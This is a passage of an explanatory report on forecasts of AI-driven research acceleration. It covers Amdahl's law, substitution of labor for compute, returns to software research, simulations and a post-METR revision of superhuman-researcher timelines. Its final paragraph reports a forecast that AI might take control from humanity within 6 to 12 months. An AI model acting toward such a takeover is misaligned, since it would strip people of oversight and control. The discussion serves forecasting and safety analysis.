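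Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection and replied that the law treats the amount of slow work as fixed, but that better judgment can reduce it. If researchers normally run 20 experiments to find one improvement and an AI system needs only four, progress is five times as fast even though each experiment takes as long as before. Newman answered that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI would probably acquire late, and that better choices can't make up for every slow activity.

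Newman later withdrew part of his objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, explaining that he had misunderstood the forecast's milestones. An AI system reaches a milestone only when it is good at all the relevant activities, including whichever one would otherwise hold up the rest. So, by definition, an AI system that outdoes the best researchers leaves no research tasks waiting for people. The difficulty is instead in building such a system, which may take much longer. Newman also still doubted that AI could get enough out of a limited supply of computing power and data.

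The benefit of better judgment is largely a guess. One commenter whom Newman quotes thought it could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same computing power. They reasoned that the best employees at AI companies may be ten times as good at using computing power as the median ones, and saw no sign of a limit. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight researchers suggests a smaller gap. The median answer was that a company whose staff all chose experiments as well as its best people would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all chose as well as its median people. Neither figure shows how much more could be gained from judgment better than that of the best humans.

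### When AI can do only some of the tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends the reasoning behind Amdahl's law to a research team with a fixed budget. (The idea production function comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.) Machines can do some of the team's tasks, and only people can do the others. The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output on every task:

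(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output on a task, and θ sets how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one to a million. If θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and the result is about 500,000. If θ is −1, the formula is a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and the result is just under 2.

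In the United States and other rich countries, labor accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Jones calculates that if θ is −1, making machines infinitely productive at all the non-labor tasks would make research only 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, because a third of the work disappears. The other factor of 1.5 comes from shifting the money saved to the tasks that people still do. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, while telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment do the rest, the limit falls to 1.44.

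Speedups can be much larger when AI takes over tasks from people. The table uses Jones's formula with the same θ and budget shares, and assumes that every machine, including AI, is infinitely productive.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

AI therefore cannot produce a tenfold speedup until it takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity required falls sharply as AI takes over more tasks. If it takes over 60% of them, machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at 80% they would need to be only about ten times as productive.

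Smaller speedups would still matter a great deal. If AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year (1.44 times as fast), living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of 15 times.

Jones bases his θ of −1 on an earlier study he did with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found about that value for the median field. That study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so the value for AI could differ. He also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that one very fast tool can't transform a field, but weaker evidence about AI that could take over most of the field's tasks.

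The limits in the table could be too high because Jones assumes that spending more on a slow task gets more of it done. That is true of programming, where a lab can hire more people, but not of waiting five years to see whether patients survive. The limits could also be too low, because his model includes little of the benefit of better decisions that make some experiments unnecessary.

Calibrating the model for a particular field requires a list of the field's tasks, the cost of a successful result from AI and from people on each task, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones suggests measuring the bottlenecks through experiments that vary the effort on individual tasks and track how the final result changes. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, is an example of a detailed task list, with 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI could do 21% of them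 when Jones wrote. An ordinary average score on such a test could mislead, because an AI that gets 95% of the tasks right may still produce nothing useful if it fails at an essential one.

### Amodei's compressed century

Jones takes his central question from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a field would achieve if its researchers were smarter and nothing else changed. He expected these returns to differ between tasks and fields. He rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world almost instantly, but he also found it implausible that slow data collection and social obstacles would leave AI with little to add.

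Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5–10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Those 5–10 years begin once there is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If 50 years become five, or 100 become ten, progress is ten times faster. This speedup is much smaller than the increase in thinking, so he was already allowing for severe limits on other parts of research.

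The baseline is what human biologists as a whole would have achieved without powerful AI. The forecast is therefore a multiplier on the whole profession's progress, and it doesn't mean that one AI system would be ten times as productive as one biologist. It also doesn't compare future progress with biology's past pace, which human biologists might not have kept up.

Jones calculates that even the country of geniuses couldn't make biology ten times as fast if people still had to do more than half of their current tasks. Amodei expects these AI systems to direct and assist teams of people as well as analyze data. That would help them organize more experiments but wouldn't make each one finish sooner.

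Better ideas could make up for some of the waiting. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) treats scientific productivity as the product of four terms: finding questions, generating ideas, designing things to test and testing them. Improving any one term tenfold therefore raises productivity tenfold. For example, if AI raised a drug candidate's chance of success from 10% to 50%, a company would need an average of two trials per success instead of ten. A company that runs one trial at a time would then succeed in a fifth of the time on average, while one that already tests ten candidates at once would save a lot of money but little time.

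Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain necessary for about a decade, and warn that experiments and clinical trials could hold back overall productivity for a long time. They also discount forecasts from the heads of AI companies, who may be too optimistic and benefit from impressing investors.

### Where AI has shortened biology projects

The biologist Ran Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (2026) that AI speeds up steps that were rarely the slow ones. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, even if the first application succeeds. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some disease studies then have to wait for the animals to age. Recruiting patients can take years, and ethics approvals, contracts and peer review add more delays. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them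 100 times as fast makes the project only about 1.05 times as fast.

Two systems described in *Nature* in 2026, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, took hours to do the reading, planning and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin had proposed testing its candidates with particular eye cells and material from photoreceptors, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads instead because they were quicker to get.

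The startup Capable built a laboratory that can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the laboratory's six main components, which also include rapid chemical synthesis, cell testing and mouse testing. To save time, Capable built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from AI.

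Capable's example also shows that people can remove many of the delays on Blekhman's list. They can speed up an approval process, though they still have to wait for mice to age. Adding up the delays also understates how much science can accelerate, because researchers can apply for their next grant while they work on the current project. Blekhman's evidence is strong against the claim that today's AI assistants have greatly accelerated biology. It is much weaker against Amodei's forecast, which concerns far more capable AI and allows for new laboratories. Better models alone wouldn't provide those laboratories, so the plan would have to include them.

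### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI research needs chips to run experiments. The calculation that reconciled Anthropic's 12-fold labor uplift with a doubling of its pace assumed that labor could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With complements, more of one input is of limited use without more of the other. The Cobb-Douglas form used in the earlier calculations has a σ of exactly 1, while Jones's θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5.

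The table shows how much research effort increases when labor grows and computing power for experiments stays the same, starting from equal weights and ignoring duplicated work.

| Increase in labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 900 times | 2.0 times | 30 times | 240 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that labor can readily replace computing power.

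Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's best models, because an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive, even though computing power was getting cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ became −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

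The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They cover only 27 company-years and include no direct figures for research computing power. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. The first estimate is also uncertain, because a different way of calculating computing prices lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

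Work in 2026 has not resolved the dispute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive and ask companies to publish detailed spending on experiments over time. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu used a very different split, though the two splits may rest on different definitions of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model that leaves out experimental computing power, so it can't be used to test whether a shortage would stop an acceleration.

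Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might learn to do this better. If an experiment one-thousandth the size of a full training run is informative enough, a company can run 1,000 of them instead of one full run. But some methods work only at large scale, and researchers who relied on small experiments would wrongly reject them.

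More efficient algorithms may speed up research less than they seem to. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that they could make training runs and experiments steadily faster, which is true for a model of fixed ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm benefits a company's largest training run as much as its experiments. If the company uses the gain to train a better model with the same chips, an experiment at that model's scale takes as much computing power as before.

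Anthropic's recent progress provides a rough check on the lowest estimates of σ. If labor and computing power have equal weights and σ is 0.5, no increase in labor could make software progress more than twice as fast. Cotra estimated from METR's findings that AI had made Anthropic's software progress two to three times as fast. If she is right, either σ is above 0.5 or labor has more than half the weight. This evidence is weak because METR's figure is very uncertain, but it counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless without more chips.

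### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered Forethought's scenario of 30 AI copies per employee working at 30 times human speed, which gives 900 times as much labor, while computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. Each speedup in the table is the number of years of ordinary progress divided by the number of years the researcher expected that progress to take in the scenario.

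| Researcher | One past project | 3–5 years of ordinary progress | 10 or more years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 2–3 times |
| B | 2–10 times | 3.3 times | No estimate |
| C | 8–11 times, possibly far more | No estimate | 20 times |
| D | 10 times | 10 times | 2.5–3.3 times |
| E | No estimate | 3 times | 5–10 times |

Most of the researchers thought that waiting for experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. They disagreed about how far AI could get around this. Their estimates of the benefit ranged from 5% to tenfold for running smaller experiments, and from 5% to 100-fold for setting better priorities. One researcher argued that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.

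Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the researchers' direct answers average about a 5-fold speedup, while the researchers' estimates for individual improvements multiply to an average of about 14-fold. The interviews are better evidence that limited computing power would greatly reduce the benefit of a 900-fold increase in labor than evidence for any particular speedup. The sample is also tiny, and Forethought thinks it best represents researchers who expect fast progress.

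*AI 2027*'s 25-fold multiplier relies partly on these interviews. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average answer of 5 to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 because the AI systems in their scenario would all be as good as the best researcher. A second method started from informal polls about working with less computing power. They guessed that researchers at leading companies would keep 40% of their pace with a tenth of the computing power, and about 22% with a thirtieth. Making everyone 30 times as fast leaves a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, so progress becomes 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times as fast. After adjusting for extra copies, greater ability and less variety, they got 26. A third method, which multiplied separate estimates for each improvement, gave 417. They set that result aside because it felt too high, so the agreement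 between the first two methods is less reassuring than it looks.

### Mathematics, AI research and medicine

Mathematics comes closest of any field to depending only on thinking. The AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture didn't have to wait for a physical experiment. A commenter on Newman's essay used mathematics as a test case for his objection. The commenter expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast if a billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians worked at 1,000 times normal speed. Having many different activities therefore doesn't limit a field's speedup if AI can do them all.

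AI experiments vary widely in length. Researchers can test a faster piece of code within minutes, but Chan and colleagues note that a major training run can take three months or more. A company can avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could cause progress to speed up briefly and then slow down. If two necessary computations each use half of a model's computing power and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the total saving cannot exceed half.

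AI can choose a better drug candidate, but a clinical trial still takes five years to measure whether patients survive that long. Researchers can sometimes use an earlier sign, such as a shrinking tumor, but they need evidence that it predicts survival. Enrolling more patients makes the result more precise but does not shorten the five-year wait.

The next table applies Amdahl's law to three invented projects in which AI makes all the thinking 100 times as fast and changes nothing else.

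| Project | Share of original time spent thinking | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 99% | 50 times |
| AI experiment | 50% | 2.0 times |
| Clinical trial | 10% | 1.1 times |

The three speedups average about 18, which is far from any of them. A hospital that planned for new treatments to arrive 18 times as fast would be badly wrong, as would a mathematician who expected the clinical trial's 10% improvement.

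## How the baseline changes forecasts of takeoff

Imagine that an AI company with 2,000 researchers builds a system that can do everything a top researcher can, at ordinary human speed, and has enough chips to run a million copies. The table compares this workforce with each baseline.

| Baseline | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One top researcher | One copy ÷ one person | 1 |
| The company's staff, by headcount | 1,000,000 ÷ 2,000 | 500 |
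| The staff's effective labor | 500^0.6 | 42 |
| The company's earlier pace of software progress | √42 | 6.5 |
| The company's earlier pace of overall progress | 0.5 + 0.5 × 6.5 | 3.7 |
| All the world's researchers, by headcount | 1 million ÷ 10.7 million | 0.09 |

The figures assume a parallelism exponent (λ) of 0.6, equal weights for labor and experiments, and no extra computing power for experiments. They also assume that software normally supplies half of all progress and that the other half, from larger training runs, continues at its usual pace.

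The same amount of labor could come from fewer, faster copies. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a company that fully automates its research could run about 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which is a million researchers' worth of labor. Compared with a company of 2,000 people, that is ten times as many workers, each 50 times as fast. If diminishing returns apply only to the number of workers, effective labor rises about 200-fold instead of 42-fold, and overall progress becomes 7.6 times as fast instead of 3.7.

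Takeoff looks almost instant when measured by headcount. The company already has the chips, so on the day AI matches one top researcher, it can run enough copies to outnumber its whole staff. If each copy initially needed 1,000 times as much computing power, the company could run only 1,000 copies instead of a million. If the cost of running the system then fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated for AI generally, the copies would match the staff in number in about three months. A million copies growing 25-fold a year would outnumber the world's researchers in about nine months.

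Takeoff is smaller and more gradual when measured against the pace of progress just before it. AI assistants speed up research long before they can replace a researcher, so progress is already faster when the new system arrives. If AI had already made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a rise to 3.7 times would only slightly more than double the previous month's pace. The assistants would also have helped find many of the easiest improvements, leaving harder ones for the million copies of the new system.

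### When a speedup compounds

A company that stayed at 3.7 times its old pace would make 37 years' worth of progress in a decade. The pace will keep rising only if each improvement in AI adds enough research labor to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling requires only three papers, and each later one requires 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. They keep getting shorter, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Real software would reach physical limits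 before the eight months were up.

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Here, software "doubles" whenever it improves by as much as having twice as many copies would. In terms of the idea production function:

r = λ × weight on labor ÷ β

Recall that β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. The size of the effect also depends on λ and the weight on labor (w):

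length of the next doubling ÷ length of the last one = 2^(λw(1/r − 1))

The next table applies this formula to the company with a million copies, assuming that its software used to double every three months. Software now progresses 6.5 times as fast, so the first doubling takes two weeks.

| r | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Ordinary years of software progress in the first year |
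|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 9% longer | 3.4 |
| 1 | None | 6.5 |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 15 |
| 2.5 | 12% shorter | No finite answer after four months |

In all four cases, the company starts with the same score on every baseline, but its software progress in the first year ranges from about three years' worth to far more than any plausible limit would allow. The table's two bottom rows are too high because they hold r constant, when r should fall as easy improvements run out.

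Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. AI could do all of a company's research and still meet diminishing returns.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. The effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1, and fade if it is below 1. A company could pass this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress very fast without reaching it, so a progress multiplier of 2 doesn't show whether a company has passed the threshold.

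### Estimating the returns to software research

Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2. Forethought started from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition and made a series of adjustments, which it describes in later work.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image-recognition training | 1.4 |
| A more capable model is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
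| Fine-tuning and other work after pretraining also helps | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| No larger hardware arrives with easy improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

Epoch AI's range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4, and Forethought's final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the critical value of 1, so a slightly different judgment about any one of them could change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

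With Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 1 for β and Forethought's values for λ and the weight on labor, r falls to 0.3, or to 0.6 if each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of copies, as Forethought assumes. If software efficiency has instead grown tenfold a year, β is about one half and r returns to 1.2. Uncertainty about the past pace of software progress is therefore enough to change the forecast.

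An r above 1 may not be enough to sustain acceleration either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* adds the condition that researchers can readily substitute for computing power. If they can't, a fixed supply of experiments eventually stops the acceleration, however many AI researchers the company adds. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes collecting new evidence on r, which seems more useful than further adjusting data from image recognition.

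### Simulating the first year

Davidson and Houlden's simulations start from Forethought's scenario of 30 AI copies per researcher at 30 times human speed. Computing power then stays fixed. The simulations vary four quantities:

- The initial speedup in software progress ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The initial r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The product of λ and the weight on labor ranges from 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3.
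- Software can advance by 6 to 16 years' worth of overall AI progress before reaching its limits, and r falls steadily to zero along the way.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of past progress, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. They estimate a 57% chance of at least three years of overall progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least ten. Within four months, the chances are 41% and 12%. Starting the simulation earlier, with AI gradually taking over the research, raises the chance of at least ten years of progress within one year to 32%, partly because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

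The 57% estimate depends little on compounding. Davidson and Houlden treat every doubling of the initial speedup as equally likely, which gives a 60% chance that the speedup is at least 6. A company that maintained a speedup of 6 for a year would make three years of overall progress. Compounding matters much more for shorter periods. Without compounding, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be only 21%, because the initial speedup would have to be at least 18.

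The distance to the limits is mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden estimate it from reasons AI might learn more efficiently than people do, such as better training data and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. They also assume nobody pauses the research to check its safety or understand the results. But they leave out growth in computing power, which would make progress faster.

Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, considers what happens when r is below 1 and computing power keeps growing. Automation still speeds up progress for two reasons. The research workforce used to grow only as fast as the company could hire, but AI researchers become more numerous and more capable as computing power grows. Better software also helps to produce further improvements. If r is one half, a 1% improvement leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. In general, feedback multiplies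 progress by:

1 ÷ (1 − r)

This is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. So full automation might only double the overall pace, and METR estimated that Anthropic had already sped up by about that much without it. The two figures have different baselines, though. Davidson compares steady growth before and after automation, and his calculator leaves out the burst of progress when a huge AI workforce first starts work.

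### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's finding led several forecasters to expect takeoff much sooner. Lifland and colleagues interpret it as meaning that AI had sped up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even the most aggressive of the forecasts they had published less than three months earlier gave this less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. According to thezvi, Lifland's median had been around 2030.

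An SAR is AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. The baseline is a team, so enormous numbers of copies of the AI could make up for some weakness in each one. Because the human team has no AI, people working with an SAR might still do better than the SAR alone. Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast when an SAR will arrive.

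| What the method extends or assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill in choosing what to try, at the recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their labor uplift | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The growing labor uplift from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
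| A simple model by Davidson, if software can improve explosively on its own | Sometime in 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to futures with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic. Extending the staff's estimates probably gives a date that is too early if staff overrate their productivity, while extending research taste at a constant rate gives one that is too late if automation speeds up further progress.

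The February date is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues got it by discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. They had considered a 1.7-fold speedup very unlikely, so this left a small set of unusual futures in which AI was already very good at research. If their model was wrong for some other reason, those futures may not be a reliable basis for predicting 2027. The forecast date moved later when they also required AI's speedup in May to have been only 1.2-fold. They investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

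AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had earlier moved the group's forecasts in the other direction. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, largely because it predicted smaller speedups before then. The new forecasts reverse much of that delay, based on evidence that comes mostly from one company.

Cotra argues that an extrapolation she calls naive leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Researchers who are ten times as productive build better AI, which makes them more productive still. This is plausible, but METR compared only two periods, and a faster pace in the second doesn't show that the pace is still rising. The acceleration could continue, level off or fade as improvements become harder to find.

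Other forecasters accept the direction of the change but not its size. thezvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close existed by the end of 2028. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball of OpenAI describes more basic doubts among people in the industry. Some complained that Anthropic's redactions left METR's public report lacking rigor, and others pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing faster than its models' abilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also spend heavily on compute for experiments and for running agents.

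### Is the feedback too weak?

The futurist Ramez Naam expects very fast progress but no runaway takeoff. He calculates that the feedback from AI to better AI is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. If his measure is equivalent to r, then r would be 0.1 to 0.2, well below the bottom of Forethought's range. Davidson's formula would then give a feedback boost of only 1.1 to 1.25 times.

Much of Naam's evidence in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is about how little extra research companies get from extra AI. Naam reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments were a good measure of output, output would grow as roughly the 0.1 power of token use, and doubling it would take about 1,000 times as many tokens.

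But the number of experiments is a poor measure of output when chips are scarce. A company with a fixed supply of chips can't run many more experiments, however much it uses AI, although it may choose better ones. OpenAI's agents may also use tokens for work unrelated to experiments. The comparison is good evidence that research doesn't increase in proportion to AI activity, but it doesn't measure how much the value of the research has risen.

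Naam also argues that adding agents does little to help them solve harder problems. In the largest tests he reviewed, each tenfold increase in agents added the same gain as the last or a smaller one. Suppose output is zero with one agent and rises by one unit with each tenfold increase. A million agents then produce 6 units, only twice the 3 units that a thousand produce. At a λ of 0.6, the million would produce 63 times as much as the thousand. Naam notes that Chan and colleagues assume an even larger benefit, with the rate of software improvement rising 2.6-fold each time effective research labor doubles.

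Naam's evidence counts strongly against that assumption if all the agents work on one problem. But AI research consists of many problems, and he agrees that more agents can solve many problems sooner. A company could assign 1,000 agents to each of 1,000 projects, which would help until it ran out of worthwhile projects or of chips to test the results.

Today's feedback might also be weak because people still do essential parts of the work. In Anthropic's data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own. If people are the bottleneck, automating their part could suddenly strengthen the feedback. Naam replies that improvements would still get harder to find after full automation. He is right, but r could still be above or below 1.

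Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes support for both positions. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in 2026. He thinks both fields contain many results that a very persistent researcher can reach. This is a good reason to expect AI to become a strong researcher, but progress might still be slower in AI research than in mathematics, because AI research requires experiments on scarce chips and proofs do not.

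Two members of Cunningham's group at METR (2026) reviewed the likely obstacles, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. They found no overwhelming evidence that any of these would stop an acceleration early and concluded that a long and rapid one was possible. They considered the most uncertain part of the feedback to be the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress. According to thezvi, METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version. Naam's estimate remains a serious reason to doubt an imminent explosion, but it depends on rough measures of AI that is still an assistant.

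### What a year of progress means

Forecasts often express takeoff in years of ordinary progress, but forecasters define an ordinary year differently. Forethought treats it as a tenfold increase in effective compute, while Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt uses about 15-fold. The same millionfold increase therefore counts as six years of progress for Forethought and about five for Greenblatt.

Neither figure shows what the AI could do. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after full automation. He suggests that each tenfold increase could give a company three times as many copies of the AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise each copy's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession.

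A standard deviation measures how spread out people's abilities are. In a profession of two million people whose abilities follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks around 300,000th, and someone three above ranks around 2,700th. An ability five above the median is slightly better than that of the best person in the profession.

Greenblatt starts with 20,000 copies of an AI running at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the world's tenth-best AI researcher. After the millionfold increase, the company has about 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed. They do as much work as four billion people. Each copy is about six standard deviations better than the best human, which is slightly more than the gap between a median professional and the best in the world.

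The estimate of 1.2 is very rough. It is based partly on exams where GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher. Exams designed for people may not show how ability grows beyond the human range, and Greenblatt warns that even a large gain in ability might help little in some fields.

He also suggests measuring future progress by how long AI takes to go from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few. If this takes two years at the normal rate of progress, five more years at that rate will cover the same distance 2.5 times. But the baseline has to exclude any earlier speedup. If AI covers the distance in one calendar year while progress is already three times as fast as normal, that year counts as three normal years, and five more normal years would cover the distance only about 1.7 times. Counting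 the accelerated year as one normal year would give five times, greatly exaggerating the likely gain in ability.

### Takeoff measured by economic output

Measures of research progress may not show when AI starts to change life outside AI companies. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that takeoff will be slow because someone will build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the world.

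By the test he proposed, which AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has been growing. Compared with the decades or centuries that Bostrom called slow, this would count as a moderate or even fast-moving takeoff.

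*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still fail this test. If AI adds little to the economy until it can do most jobs, output might barely change for years and then double in a single year.

A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how AI's growth rate affects whether a takeoff counts as slow. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output's rise from almost nothing to 100% of human output nearly doubles the total, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

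If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 12.5% as much as people do. Total output has not come close to doubling over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI output has grown at a constant rate. In a real economy, AI also needs factories, land and people to do the work it can't, which would delay both the four-year and the one-year doubling.

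A takeoff within one company may also not show up in economic output. If the company with a million copies used them all for its own research, it could make more than six years of software progress in a year while world output hardly changed. Output is a good measure of when most people will notice AI's effects, but a poor warning of dangerous abilities that a company has developed and not yet sold. Davidson's older measure, the share of jobs AI could do, falls between economic output and software progress. Astral Codex Ten reports his forecast that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman less than a year later.

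Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. According to thezvi, he said in November 2026 that AI might take control from humanity within 6 to 12 months. World output has been growing by only a few percent a year, so if AI took control that soon, it would do so before output had doubled within four years, which he had proposed as the sign of a slow takeoff.
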